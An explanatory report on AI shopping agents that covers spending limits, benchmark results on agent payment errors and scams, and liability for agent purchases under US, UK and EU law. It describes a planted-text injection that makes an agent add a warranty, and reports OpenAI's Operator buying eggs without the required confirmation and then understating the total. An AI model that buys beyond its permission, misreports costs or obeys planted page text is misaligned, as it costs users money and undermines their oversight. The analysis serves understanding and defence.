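If the club set each limit at exactly the expected price, it would block some legitimate purchases, because many sellers first make a small test charge to see whether a card works. The test is usually for one or two dollars, euros or pounds, according to *Lifespan and FAQ of our single-use cards* by Spendesk, which provides cards to businesses. This charge can leave too little on the card for the purchase, so Spendesk advises customers to request slightly more than the price.

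Test charges can also close a single-use card too early. Stripe tries to prevent this by not counting an approved charge of $1 or less unless the seller collects it. It allows only one such test per single-use card and declines a second. An approved test of $2 would count as the card's one payment, so the card would close before the agent could buy anything. Declined charges don't count, so an agent that enters an amount above the limit, for example, can try again.

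Some legitimate purchases need more than one payment. A hotel may ask for $100 at booking and another $20 for room service, and Stripe treats the $20 as a new authorization request. Some shops split an order into several charges. Spendesk recommends a reusable card for hotels, car rentals and subscriptions, so fewer payments fail, but the buyer loses some of the protection of a single-use card.

The cost of a looser limit depends on how many payments the card allows. Raising the per-payment limit from $80 to $90 adds $10 to the possible loss on a single-use card, but $500 on a card that closes after 50 payments. For one-off purchases, a single-use card with a small margin seems the best choice, because the margin prevents many failures at little extra risk. For regular purchases, the club would do better with a merchant lock, a monthly limit and a shared cap across its cards.

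Failed purchases cause problems too. The agent may miss a sale price or turn to a worse seller that accepts the card. It may also have to ask a person for help, and if this happens often, the club ends up doing much of the work it wanted to avoid. A club that buys inexpensive, returnable shoes can reasonably accept looser limits than a company whose agent orders custom machinery.

### Mistakes that a limit can't detect

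Limits work best against mistakes that change the price, the seller or the number of payments. If the agent places one $800 order for ten pairs of shoes instead of one, the $100 limit blocks the payment. If it keeps reordering the same pair, a single-use card blocks every payment after the first.

But a limit can't distinguish the size 9 shoes from the size 10 pair. The club's server can't either, because Stripe's approval request doesn't list the items in the basket. The server could use the order number attached to the card to look up what the agent was supposed to buy, but it could confirm only that the seller and price were correct.

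A system that can see the basket can check more of the purchase. *TrustBound* takes payment details directly from the seller's signed checkout, and rejects a $200 checkout if the agent presents it as a $1 purchase. This can stop an agent from misreporting the price, but it doesn't establish which size the member wanted, and a seller can sign an accurate checkout for the wrong shoes.

With a limit of $1,000 a month, an agent could buy 12 pairs of shoes in the wrong size for $960, and the limit would not block any of the purchases.

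## What mistakes do agents make with money?

A card limit can't detect that an agent has ordered the wrong shoes. How much this matters depends on how often agents make that mistake and what else they get wrong. Researchers have tested agents for such mistakes mainly in simulated shops, where error rates vary widely between models and types of mistake. Few losses from real purchases are well documented.

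### Six ways to lose money

Most bad purchases by an agent resemble one of these six cases:

1. **A duplicate or inflated charge.** An agent buys running shoes for $80. The shop asks for the payment again, and the agent pays another $80. In a milder version, the shop charges $104 for shoes it lists at $80.
2. **A wrong item bought on a vague instruction.** The user asks for "a good coffee maker". The agent buys a $90 espresso machine, but the user wanted filter coffee.
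3. **A purchase that breaks an express instruction but stays within the card's limits.** The user asks for running shoes in size 10. The agent orders size 9 for $80, on a card with a $100 limit.
4. **An agent deceived by a seller or by planted text.** A shop's page contains text, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI agents to add a $45 warranty to every order. The agent buys a $40 backpack and pays $85.
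5. **A stolen credential.** A thief finds a card number in the agent's logs and buys a $300 phone.
6. **A seller who does not deliver.** The agent orders a $120 desk lamp from a shop that looks genuine, and the lamp never arrives.

The agent is at fault in the coffee maker and size 9 shoe cases, because the seller did nothing wrong. In the other cases somebody else is at fault, although a more careful agent might have avoided some of the losses.

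A limit of $100 per charge would block the phone, the lamp and the $104 shoes, but only because of their price. It would also block a $120 lamp from an honest shop, and it would let the thief buy a $95 pair of headphones.

### Paying twice and paying too much

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well 12 AI models handle a client's money. Each model attempted the same 80 payment tasks once, for a total of 960 runs. In each run, the agent received a small budget, bought data from simulated sellers, and submitted an answer with an expense report. It paid in USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, and nobody could reverse a payment once it had settled. Some sellers cheated, for example by asking for a second payment or quoting more than their list price. Software then compared the payments with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's report.

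The agents failed 175 of the 960 runs, and 119 of those failures involved a payment or budget error. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent did so in 52 of 108 encounters. Agents were better at spotting inflated prices, but still accepted 60 of 343. These two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 successful scams. Some of the other failures had little to do with payment. In 25 runs the main problem was a wrong final answer, and eight runs never finished.

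Results varied widely between models. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors, while GPT-6 Luna passed only 36. Models from the same company also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for the same data, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine.

| Type of task | Runs passed by all 12 models | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
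|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation and accounting | 276 of 324 (85.2%) | 96.3% | 88.9% | 51.9% |
| Buying data within a budget | 304 of 324 (93.8%) | 100% | 100% | 74.1% |
| Dealing with dishonest sellers | 205 of 312 (65.7%) | 100% | 26.9% | 7.7% |

These results suggest that a spending cap guards against overspending, which most agents already avoid fairly well. Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only seven of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, so its ability to keep to a budget is weak evidence that it can resist a bad charge. A cap still limits rare but very large losses, such as when a software fault makes an agent keep buying. It does much less against a seller who asks for a modest amount twice.

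In one task, for example, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had each spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid the extra $0.001 and failed the task with almost half its budget left. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, and passed, although it spent more than Sonnet overall. The benchmark penalizes any duplicate payment, however small, so its failure rate doesn't measure how much money the agents lost.

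A single-use card would stop the shoe shop from charging the same card number twice. But in these tests the agents agreed to pay again, and an agent that can request a new card for each purchase could still pay twice. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment. The running club's server could do part of this by declining a second charge for an order it had already paid for.

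Checking a seller's identity doesn't reveal inflated prices. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) gives the example of a genuine seller who provides a real service but charges 30% above its own list price. The web address and payment details are correct, so every identity check passes. Six of the 20 types of fraud in the benchmark work like this. The buyer can catch the overcharge only by comparing the price charged with the list price. This is harder when the seller's page leaves out part of the total, like the resort page without taxes in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

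Chen and colleagues also gave the models 76 financial research questions and estimated that the models wasted between $21 and $70.80 of every $100, assuming spending was split equally between payments and research. The estimate includes the cost of running the AI model and counts part of that cost as wasted whenever a research answer misses points, so most of the waste isn't money lost to cheats. Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest waste, at $21, of which $19.60 came from incomplete research answers and none from payment errors.

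The benchmark has other limits. The budgets were tiny, and agents may behave differently when $80 is at stake. Each model attempted each task only once, so a small difference between two models could be luck. The test contained far more dishonest sellers than a shopper would normally meet, so nobody should expect 18% of ordinary purchases to fail. Its authors also work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that connected the tests to the AI models, so they have a commercial interest in this market.

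### Wrong products and unwanted purchases

Agents make more mistakes when users don't spell out what they want. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested this with 662 shopping tasks in which some of the user's requirements came from a description of the user or from later clarifications. The best model, Opus 4.6, found a fully suitable product in 57.1% of tasks, and the weakest did so in 19.5%. Opus 4.6 met 80.6% of the requirements stated in the request itself, but 72.8% of those in the description of the user and 68.6% of those in the clarifications. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

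Agents can fail to follow clear instructions when there are many of them. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) had agents fill baskets within a budget and use coupons. As the number of requirements grew, the failure rate for each one rose only from about 4.8% to 6.6%, but the share of tasks in which the agent met all of them dropped substantially. Most of this drop occurs because each added requirement is another chance to fail. An agent with a 6.6% chance of missing each of ten independent requirements would get the whole order right about 51% of the time (0.934¹⁰). The agents had the most trouble with requirements that connect several items, followed by quantities. A spending limit that blocks an order for ten pairs of shoes instead of two may still allow an order for three.

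Agents also buy things that nobody asked for. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B found 85% of the wanted items, more than any other agent, but about 11% of what it put in the cart didn't belong there. Some failures waste only the shopper's time. Another agent ran out of turns before completing the cart in 63% of trials.

Older models sometimes bought too hastily. *ShopSimulator* (2026) examined Claude 4 Sonnet's failed purchases and attributed nearly 80% of its errors at the "buy now" step to buying without confirming the details or after the shopper had explicitly rejected the product. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer they received in some conditions, without waiting to compare it with others. Such a purchase may not break any instruction, even if a better offer arrives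 a moment later.

Unwanted purchases differ in what the user had permitted. *HINTBench* (2026), which covers agents that go wrong without any attack, gives the example of an agent that is asked to compare three hotels and books one. That agent had no permission to buy anything. If the user had asked it to book a hotel and it hadn't checked the final price, it would have had permission to buy but skipped a necessary step. The size 9 shoes fall somewhere between these examples, since the user wanted the agent to buy shoes but not that pair.

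### Scam websites and bad suppliers

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites from reported cases and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Six models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones like Claude Haiku 5.5, completed the harmful step in 11% to 35% of cases. They were more likely to pay than to give away passwords or access to a digital wallet. One agent sent a $150 deposit to a private owner even though the website stated that the deposit would not count toward the rent.

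When Wu and colleagues asked directly whether a website was legitimate, the models identified 88% to 100% of the scams. During a task, however, some agents noticed something suspicious and continued anyway, sometimes because they took the user's request as permission to accept whatever terms the website added. A one-sentence warning made the agents harder to deceive, but they then completed fewer purchases on legitimate sites. A tight card limit can likewise block legitimate purchases as well as fraudulent ones.

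*ScamWorld* may underestimate the danger because each website showed a warning sign before the agent paid, which real scams don't always do. But every scam test began with the agent already on a fraudulent website, so the results don't show how often an agent would reach one. The tests also cover scams aimed at people more than text planted for agents. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey attacks on agents that pay, including planted instructions, but they describe several of their 12 attack routes as speculative because few studies demonstrate them directly.

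An agent may pay a fraudulent seller because nothing looks wrong until delivery. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) had 18 models run simulated online stores for a year and buy their stock from suppliers, about a quarter of whom were fraudulent. The share of order spending that went to fraudulent suppliers ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Suppliers that sent defective goods received 53.4% of this money, and those that sent too few goods received the next largest share. Both kinds of supplier seemed ordinary until the shipment arrived, so a person approving the first order would probably have missed the problem too.

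The agents were worse at learning from a bad delivery. Of their 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent had dealt with more than once. The agents had to work out from their own records which supplier had sent a bad batch. Fan and colleagues ran each model only five times, and the fraud figures varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money of all the models even though 18.48% of its order spending went to fraudulent suppliers. A profitable business can perhaps absorb such losses, but a consumer who pays for a $120 lamp that never arrives has no profits to offset the loss.

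### What has happened outside the laboratory

In the best-documented incident, in 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen on the delivery service Instacart without asking, according to his account in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5066*. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator then reported the total as $19.68.

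A $100 limit would have allowed this purchase. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agent hadn't. Fowler had logged in to his grocery accounts, so the agent had access to his saved cards and the safeguard depended on it asking first. Link and ChatGPT Wallet instead withhold the payment credential until the user approves.

Other reports contain far less detail. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026) mentions unauthorized credit card purchases by agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and reports incidents in Taiwan. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and doesn't include the amounts or what the users had told the agents to do.

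There is more evidence of leaked credentials than of thieves shopping with them. According to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), more than 1,800 exposed copies of OpenClaw leaked data such as access keys and login credentials. The AI Incident Database's *openclaw users* page cites a February 2026 sample by the security company Bitdefender, in which about 17% of OpenClaw add-ons appeared malicious. Some searched for private keys or access tokens and sent them to an attacker. Neither source includes a count of stolen card numbers or of purchases like the $300 phone.

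The shortage of incidents doesn't prove that agents shop safely. Most consumer wallets have approval screens, so agents make fewer unsupervised purchases that could go wrong. Banks may also be unable to identify the mistakes that do happen. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. According to TinyFish's *when the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from a company that sells web agents, neither Visa nor Mastercard has a separate dispute code for agent purchases. A dispute over the size 9 shoes would therefore be counted with disputes over purchases that people made themselves.

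## Is a purchase against instructions an unauthorized payment?

If the law counts the purchase of the size 9 shoes as an unauthorized payment, the user can usually recover some or all of the $80 without showing that the shop did anything wrong. A payment is legally unauthorized if it was made without the account holder's authority, even if the issuer approved the charge.

US law caps what a consumer can lose to unauthorized payments, and the card networks promise cardholders zero liability. The bank also has to prove that a payment was authorized, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. A user whose agent ignored an instruction therefore has good reason to call the purchase unauthorized. For the shoes, that argument would probably fail on both credit and debit cards, although US regulators have not yet said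 how the rules apply to AI agents.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, covers credit cards. *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, published by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines unauthorized use as use of a card by someone other than the cardholder who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and whose use brings the cardholder no benefit. The cardholder owes at most $50 for such use, or less if the person obtained less than that before the cardholder told the issuer.

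Actual authority is what the cardholder allowed. Part of it can be implied, as when a standing order for the weekly groceries leaves the choice of brand open. Apparent authority is what others may reasonably infer from the cardholder's actions, even if the actual permission was narrower. If a man gives his assistant his card and privately tells her to spend no more than $50 on flowers, but she spends $80, he probably has to pay because the florist had no way of knowing about the limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that the doctrine lets sellers trade with an agent without investigating every claim of authority.

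Under Regulation Z, state or other law determines whether someone has authority to use a card, so the answer could vary between states. But the official commentary directly addresses the assistant's case. If a cardholder gives someone a card and permission to use it, and that person exceeds the permission, the cardholder is liable. The cardholder remains liable until they tell the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

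An issuer that wants to hold the cardholder liable must first investigate the claim. The CFPB suggests comparing the purchase with the cardholder's earlier ones and checking where the goods went. These checks work well against thieves, but they would wrongly make the shoe purchase look authorized, because the agent bought something the user often buys and had it sent to the user's home.

### Debit cards and bank accounts

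Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. At first, it seems more favorable to the user. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit. The definition doesn't mention apparent authority, so the florist's reasonable belief wouldn't matter.

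An exclusion removes most of this protection. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer is "fully liable" when a family member or coworker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them.

The exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized. Disconnecting the agent in an app or telling it to stop buying things doesn't count as notice to the bank.

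If a transfer is unauthorized, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets these limits:

- **Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft of the access device:** at most $50.
- **Later than that:** at most $500. Transfers made after the two days count only if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented them.
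- **More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer:** no cap on transfers made after the 60 days, if the bank shows that a report would have prevented them.

These are maximums, not a share of the loss. In an example from Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a thief takes $35 with a stolen debit card, and the consumer may have to bear all $35 despite reporting the theft in time.

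The account that funds a digital wallet payment usually determines which regulation applies. The CFPB doesn't treat a wallet as a prepaid account if it only stores payment credentials and can't hold money. A purchase made with a credit card stored in such a wallet should therefore still be a credit purchase.

### The case that the user authorized the shoes

Banks argue that a payment for the wrong shoes is still authorized, because the user gave the agent a way to pay and asked it to buy shoes, and nobody had told the bank to stop it. In their view, the agent made a mistake that a careless assistant might make. The law firm Goodwin considers the matter "largely settled" between users and their banks. According to its *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, users who share their credentials with a person or an AI agent bear the consequences, unless they had told the bank that the permission was over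 or the bank broke its own security procedures.

The Consumer Bankers Association is more cautious. It warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but says it is "at best, unclear" whether letting an agent buy things gives it authority under Regulation Z. Banks would gain from Goodwin's reading, so the association's doubts deserve some weight. For debit cards, though, the wording of the exclusion makes that reading hard to dispute. Goodwin itself is more careful about credit cards, saying only that the standard "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its authority.

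Apparent authority depends on what the seller could observe, and *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* notes that observable authority is difficult to apply to autonomous systems. If an agent types a card number into an ordinary checkout form, the shop may not know that it is dealing with an agent, and so may have formed no belief about the agent's authority. An agent token gives the bank a better argument, because the cardholder has enrolled a card with a known agent and the shop can see this. The shop could not have known in either case that the user wanted a size 10.

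The user must also have received no benefit. Shoes that don't fit are still some benefit, because the user can wear them, sell them or return them. Courts don't necessarily require a large benefit. In *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case cited by the Consumer Bankers Association, a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of the account. That payment was enough to defeat a claim of unauthorized use, even if a different person had made the disputed charges.

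FBT Gibbons' *When the AI purchase goes wrong, who pays* argues for a separate category of "misauthorized" purchases, distinct from plainly authorized ones and from fraud. The term fits the shoes, since the user sent the agent shopping but didn't ask for that pair. However, neither regulation has a middle category. If the payment was unauthorized, the user bears a capped amount, and if it was authorized, the user bears the whole $80.

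*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats such mistakes as less of a concern. If a company's agents cause too many returns and chargebacks, sellers can refuse to deal with them, so the company has a strong incentive to reduce errors. This may well make agents better on average, but it doesn't help the person who already has the wrong shoes.

### Can software hold authority?

A user might argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because it only covers access given to a person, and an AI agent isn't one. Regulation E defines a "person" as a natural person or an organization, which leaves out software, and the commentary mentions family members and coworkers.

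A transfer is unauthorized only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it, so the user's claim may depend on whether the agent counts as a person. If it doesn't, and nobody else took part, the consumer presumably initiated the payment with the help of a tool. Similarly, a shopper who taps the wrong size on a phone has still made the payment, even if the shopping app is badly designed.

The user could instead argue that the company running the agent made the payment. OpenAI, for example, is an organization and therefore a person under Regulation E. This satisfies one part of the definition, but the exclusion then applies again because the user gave that company the card. This is probably the most sensible reading of the rule when a company runs the agent, since the user can also name that company when telling the bank to stop further payments. It works less well for OpenClaw, the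 open-source assistant, if users run it on their own computers. The agent then looks more like a tool, and the user still loses.

Agent tokens give the user a narrow argument that a purchase was unauthorized. Regulation E describes an access device as something that "may be used by the consumer" to make transfers. A token that only an agent can use arguably falls outside this description, and the card network issues it, not the user. The user could say that the AI company paid without authority, using a credential that the user never furnished. The bank would answer that the user started the arrangement by storing a card with the company. The bank's answer seems stronger, but it is untested.

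A fingerprint or face scan is good evidence that the user approved something, but FBT Gibbons' *The authority problem* points out that an authenticated purchase is not necessarily an authorized one. In the shoe example, the scan proves only that the user agreed to pay $80.

### The shoes, the warranty and the stolen number

Three of the test cases raise the question of authority most directly.

| Purchase | Credit card | Debit card |
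|---|---|---|
| Size 9 shoes instead of size 10, $80 | Probably authorized: the user bears $80 | Probably authorized: the user bears $80 |
| $40 backpack with a $45 warranty added by hidden text | Uncertain, with a reasonable argument for the user | Probably authorized: the user bears $85 |
| $300 phone bought by a thief with a number from the agent's logs | Unauthorized: the user bears nothing if the thief used only the card details online | Unauthorized: the user bears up to $50 if they report it promptly |

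The two regulations reach the same result for the shoes in different ways. A credit card issuer relies on the agent's authority and on the commentary about people who exceed their authority. A debit card issuer needs only to show that the user gave the agent access.

The backpack purchase is harder to classify because somebody deceived the agent. For debit cards, the CFPB's fraud protection covers a transfer by a person who obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud. The agent obtained the device honestly and was deceived only later, so this protection doesn't seem to apply. For credit cards, the protection also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A cardholder could argue that the shop did this by hiding an instruction in its page. The issuer would say that the agent initiated the transaction and that the shop only influenced it. Even if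 the cardholder wins, the claim should arguably cover only the $45 warranty, since the cardholder wanted the backpack.

The user would have a much better claim if the hidden text made the agent reveal the card number and a criminal then used it to buy something. The criminal, not the agent, would have made that purchase, and the user never gave the criminal any authority.

These rules were written for cases like the stolen number. The thief had no authority, and the user received no phone. If the number belonged to a credit card, the user doesn't owe even the $50, because the CFPB says a cardholder has no liability when someone without authority orders goods online using only the card number and other details printed on the card.

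A debit card user who delays reporting a stolen number can lose more money. Suppose the thief buys the $300 phone on the day the user learns of the theft, and the user doesn't report it. A week later, the thief buys a second $300 phone. If the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented the second purchase, the user could have to bear $50 of the first and all of the second, or $350 in total. This assumes that copying a number counts as theft of an access device, which seems likely because the definition includes codes. The networks' zero-liability policies would normally reduce the $350 to nothing, subject to their conditions.

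The columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked the AI agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43. If the saved card was a credit card, he could argue that Operator had no authority to make purchases at all, rather than that it exceeded authority he had given it. With a debit card his argument would be weaker, because the exclusion from the definition of an unauthorized transfer depends on whom the consumer gave access to the account, not on what the consumer wanted done with it. In either case, the bank could also argue that he benefited from the purchase because he received the eggs.

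### Does the contract bind the user?

The rules on unauthorized payments determine whether the bank must refund the money. Whether the user has agreed to buy the shoes is a separate question of contract law, and it can have a different answer.

Most US states, but not New York, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the act defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or other automated means, that acts "without review or action by an individual". Two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or read the terms. An AI agent that orders from a shop's automated checkout seems to fit this description closely, although the drafters were thinking of much simpler software.

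The user therefore can't get out of the purchase just by saying they never saw the order. Under the act, a contract *may* be formed this way, which leaves room for other objections based on the ordinary rules about mistakes and about what the parties agreed. But the shop in this case offered size 9 shoes and received an order for size 9 shoes, so it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

The act also has a provision, which Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* lists among the relevant laws, on errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A shopper who types 10 pairs instead of 1 into a shop's automated checkout might be able to use it. Here, the user gave the right instruction and the user's own agent made the error, so the provision doesn't appear to help.

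Companies can also use their own terms to remove some of the doubt, as Stripe does by making an agent's transactions binding on Link users. Such terms mainly apply between the user and the wallet company. They can't override a consumer's protection under Regulation Z or Regulation E, because a private agreement can't raise the consumer's liability above the legal caps, though it may lower it.

### Consent in the UK and the EU

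Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the way the payer and the payment provider had agreed. Somebody else can start the payment on the payer's behalf, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, a company that sells chargeback software. Whether an AI agent's purchase is authorized therefore depends on whether it fell within the payer's consent, not on whether software is a person.

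If an agent orders shoes in the wrong size, but the user approved the $80 payment to the shop with a fingerprint, the payment was probably authorized. The user agreed to the amount and the seller, and the wrong size is a problem with the order. The answer is less clear when the user has given only general instructions. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives the example of an agent that books the cheapest journey that meets a set of preferences. The user consented to some journey, but perhaps not to one with a six-hour wait at night.

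Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects disputes to depend on the regulations' rules on consent, on the payer's duty to follow the issuer's terms, and on who bears the loss from an unauthorized payment. UK payment providers usually bear that loss unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A user who pastes a card number into a chat might show that the agent went beyond their consent, but the issuer could reply that sharing the number broke the card's terms. Whether sharing it was grossly negligent would depend on the facts.

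The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which opened in July 2026, asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorized payments need updating for AI agents. It closed on October 6, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

The UK regulations are based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which uses the same basic test of consent in an agreed form. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that would replace much of the directive. According to Chargeflow, no EU or UK law in force as of November 2026 was written for purchases by AI agents.

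That may change with the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026. Companies that offer shopping agents would have to let consumers choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, such as those above a certain price, or none. Consumers would keep their rights even if they let the agent buy without confirmation. But the proposal leaves the validity of each contract to national law and doesn't cover financial services, so it wouldn't decide who pays for the shoes. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act took effect.

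### Guidance and rulings in 2026

In November 2026, Chargeflow could find no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. In September, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller named liability as one of the unsolved problems of shopping by AI agents. The same month, Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was too early for new laws on AI agents and warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame, though his remarks have no legal force.

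The most specific new rule comes from Visa. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agentic payments on April 18. Chargeflow reports that the October 24 edition makes the cardholder responsible for any actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider", Visa's term for a company whose agents can pay. The same rules require the agent to use only criteria the cardholder has set. An agent that orders size 9 instead of size 10 seems to break this requirement, yet the cardholder is responsible for the purchase.

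Visa's rule can't override the legal caps on a consumer's liability, but it could weaken a user's claim under Visa's own zero-liability policy, which is often more generous than the law. The rule doesn't stop users from making a claim against the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers the relationship between the user and that company far less settled than the one between the user and the bank.

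In March 2026, a US federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity. The court found that Perplexity's shopping agent may have broken federal hacking law by using Amazon's site against Amazon's wishes, even though the user had permitted it, according to Patel in *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction*. The agent's access was unauthorized because Amazon had forbidden it, whereas in the shoe purchase the shop was happy to sell and the user objects. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a bank must refund the $80, and Regulation Z's apparent authority test was still untested for AI agents in November.

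Some in the industry see little need for new law. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) quotes Jodie Kelley, the head of a payments trade association, who told Congress in January that many existing principles, including consent and liability, already apply to agents. She may be right, but if the existing rules apply to an AI agent as they do to a family member with a borrowed card, the consumer pays for the agent's mistakes. The center has asked the CFPB to change Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.

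## Which mistakes can a chargeback or return undo?

An issuer can reverse even a payment the user authorized if the seller did something wrong. Card networks allow chargebacks when a lamp never arrives, for example, or when a shop charges twice for the same pair of shoes. A chargeback is harder to get if the agent ordered shoes in the wrong size, because the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. The user usually has a better chance of getting the money back by returning the shoes.

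### From complaint to final decision

Suppose an agent uses a Visa card on March 1 to buy the $120 desk lamp. The lamp should arrive by March 10 but never does. Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2025), a guide for sellers that the company updated in October 2026, gives these steps and deadlines:

1. The user asks the shop for a refund, as Visa generally expects, and then complains to the issuer. For a missing delivery, the usual 120 days start on the expected delivery date, so the user has until July 8.
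2. If the issuer finds the claim valid, it files a chargeback, takes the $120 from the acquirer and gives the user a provisional credit.
3. The acquirer has 30 days to respond with the shop's evidence, such as a tracking record. The shop gets less time than that. Adyen, for example, gives sellers 9 days for payments it processes locally in the US and Canada, and 18 days elsewhere. If the deadline passes without a response, the shop's side loses.
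4. If the evidence doesn't convince the issuer, it has 30 days to start pre-arbitration. The acquirer then has 30 days to answer.
5. If the acquirer still refuses to pay, the issuer has 10 days to ask Visa for a final decision.

A dispute that uses all this time reaches Visa about 100 days after the chargeback. Few disputes over a $120 lamp are likely to get that far, because Visa charges $600 for a ruling, and even a bank with a good case might give up the $120 rather than risk paying that fee.

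For pre-orders, travel and some other purchases with a long wait, the user's time limit to complain can extend to 540 days after the payment. Nuvei, a payment processor, also counts the 120 days from the expected delivery date when goods arrive but don't match their description.

Mastercard's filing limits are the same, according to Chargeflow, but its early stages differ. Mastercard first contacts the seller, who can offer a refund or voucher, or send evidence. A formal chargeback follows if the seller doesn't respond, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026). The seller's side then has 45 days to answer, according to ChargebackWin's *Mastercard chargeback*, an anonymous consumer guide.

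If an agent orders from a shop that gives no delivery date and the order never arrives, the user may have to wait a month before the card issuer can file a chargeback. Quavo's *Goods or Services Not Provided*, which appears to describe Mastercard's rule, tells issuers to wait 30 days after the purchase in such cases and to file within 120 days of settlement.

### Dispute grounds other than fraud

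Besides fraud and missing authorization, the card networks' main grounds for a dispute are processing errors and consumer disputes. The table uses the names listed by Valitor, a payment company, and in Visa's *Merchant disputes*.

| Dispute ground | What the cardholder claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate processing | The seller charged twice for one purchase | Two $80 charges for one pair of shoes |
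| Incorrect amount | The charge differs from the correct amount | A $104 charge for an $80 order |
| Not received | The seller never delivered | The lamp never arrives |
| Not as described or defective | The product doesn't match the seller's description or doesn't work | The order says size 10, but the box contains size 9 |
| Misrepresentation | The seller misled the buyer about the terms | A "free" trial that costs $60 |
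| Cancelled recurring transaction | The seller kept charging after the buyer cancelled | Another month of a coffee subscription |
| Cancelled merchandise or services | The buyer cancelled or returned the purchase, but the seller kept the money | The shop takes back the shoes and keeps the $80 |
| Credit not processed | The seller agreed to a refund but never sent it | The shop confirms an $80 refund that never arrives |

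Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) similarly has separate entries for goods that the seller did not provide and goods that were defective or not as described.

All of these complaints concern something the seller did or failed to do. The issuer can check them against documents such as the product listing, order confirmation, receipt and tracking record. Those documents don't include the user's instruction to the agent, which the shop never saw. "Not as described" refers to the seller's description, so a buyer normally can't use it to dispute a product that matches its listing, even if the product is useless to them.

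### How the test cases turn out

Whether a chargeback can undo a duplicate charge depends on whether the agent placed one order or two. If the shop charged $80 twice for one order, the user can dispute the second charge. But if the agent placed two orders and the shop shipped both, the user has bought two pairs of shoes, and the shop can answer a dispute with two order numbers and two delivery records.

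Many of the repeat payments in *Agent Money Benchmark* were like the first situation and would have had a good chance of being reversed if the agents had paid by card.

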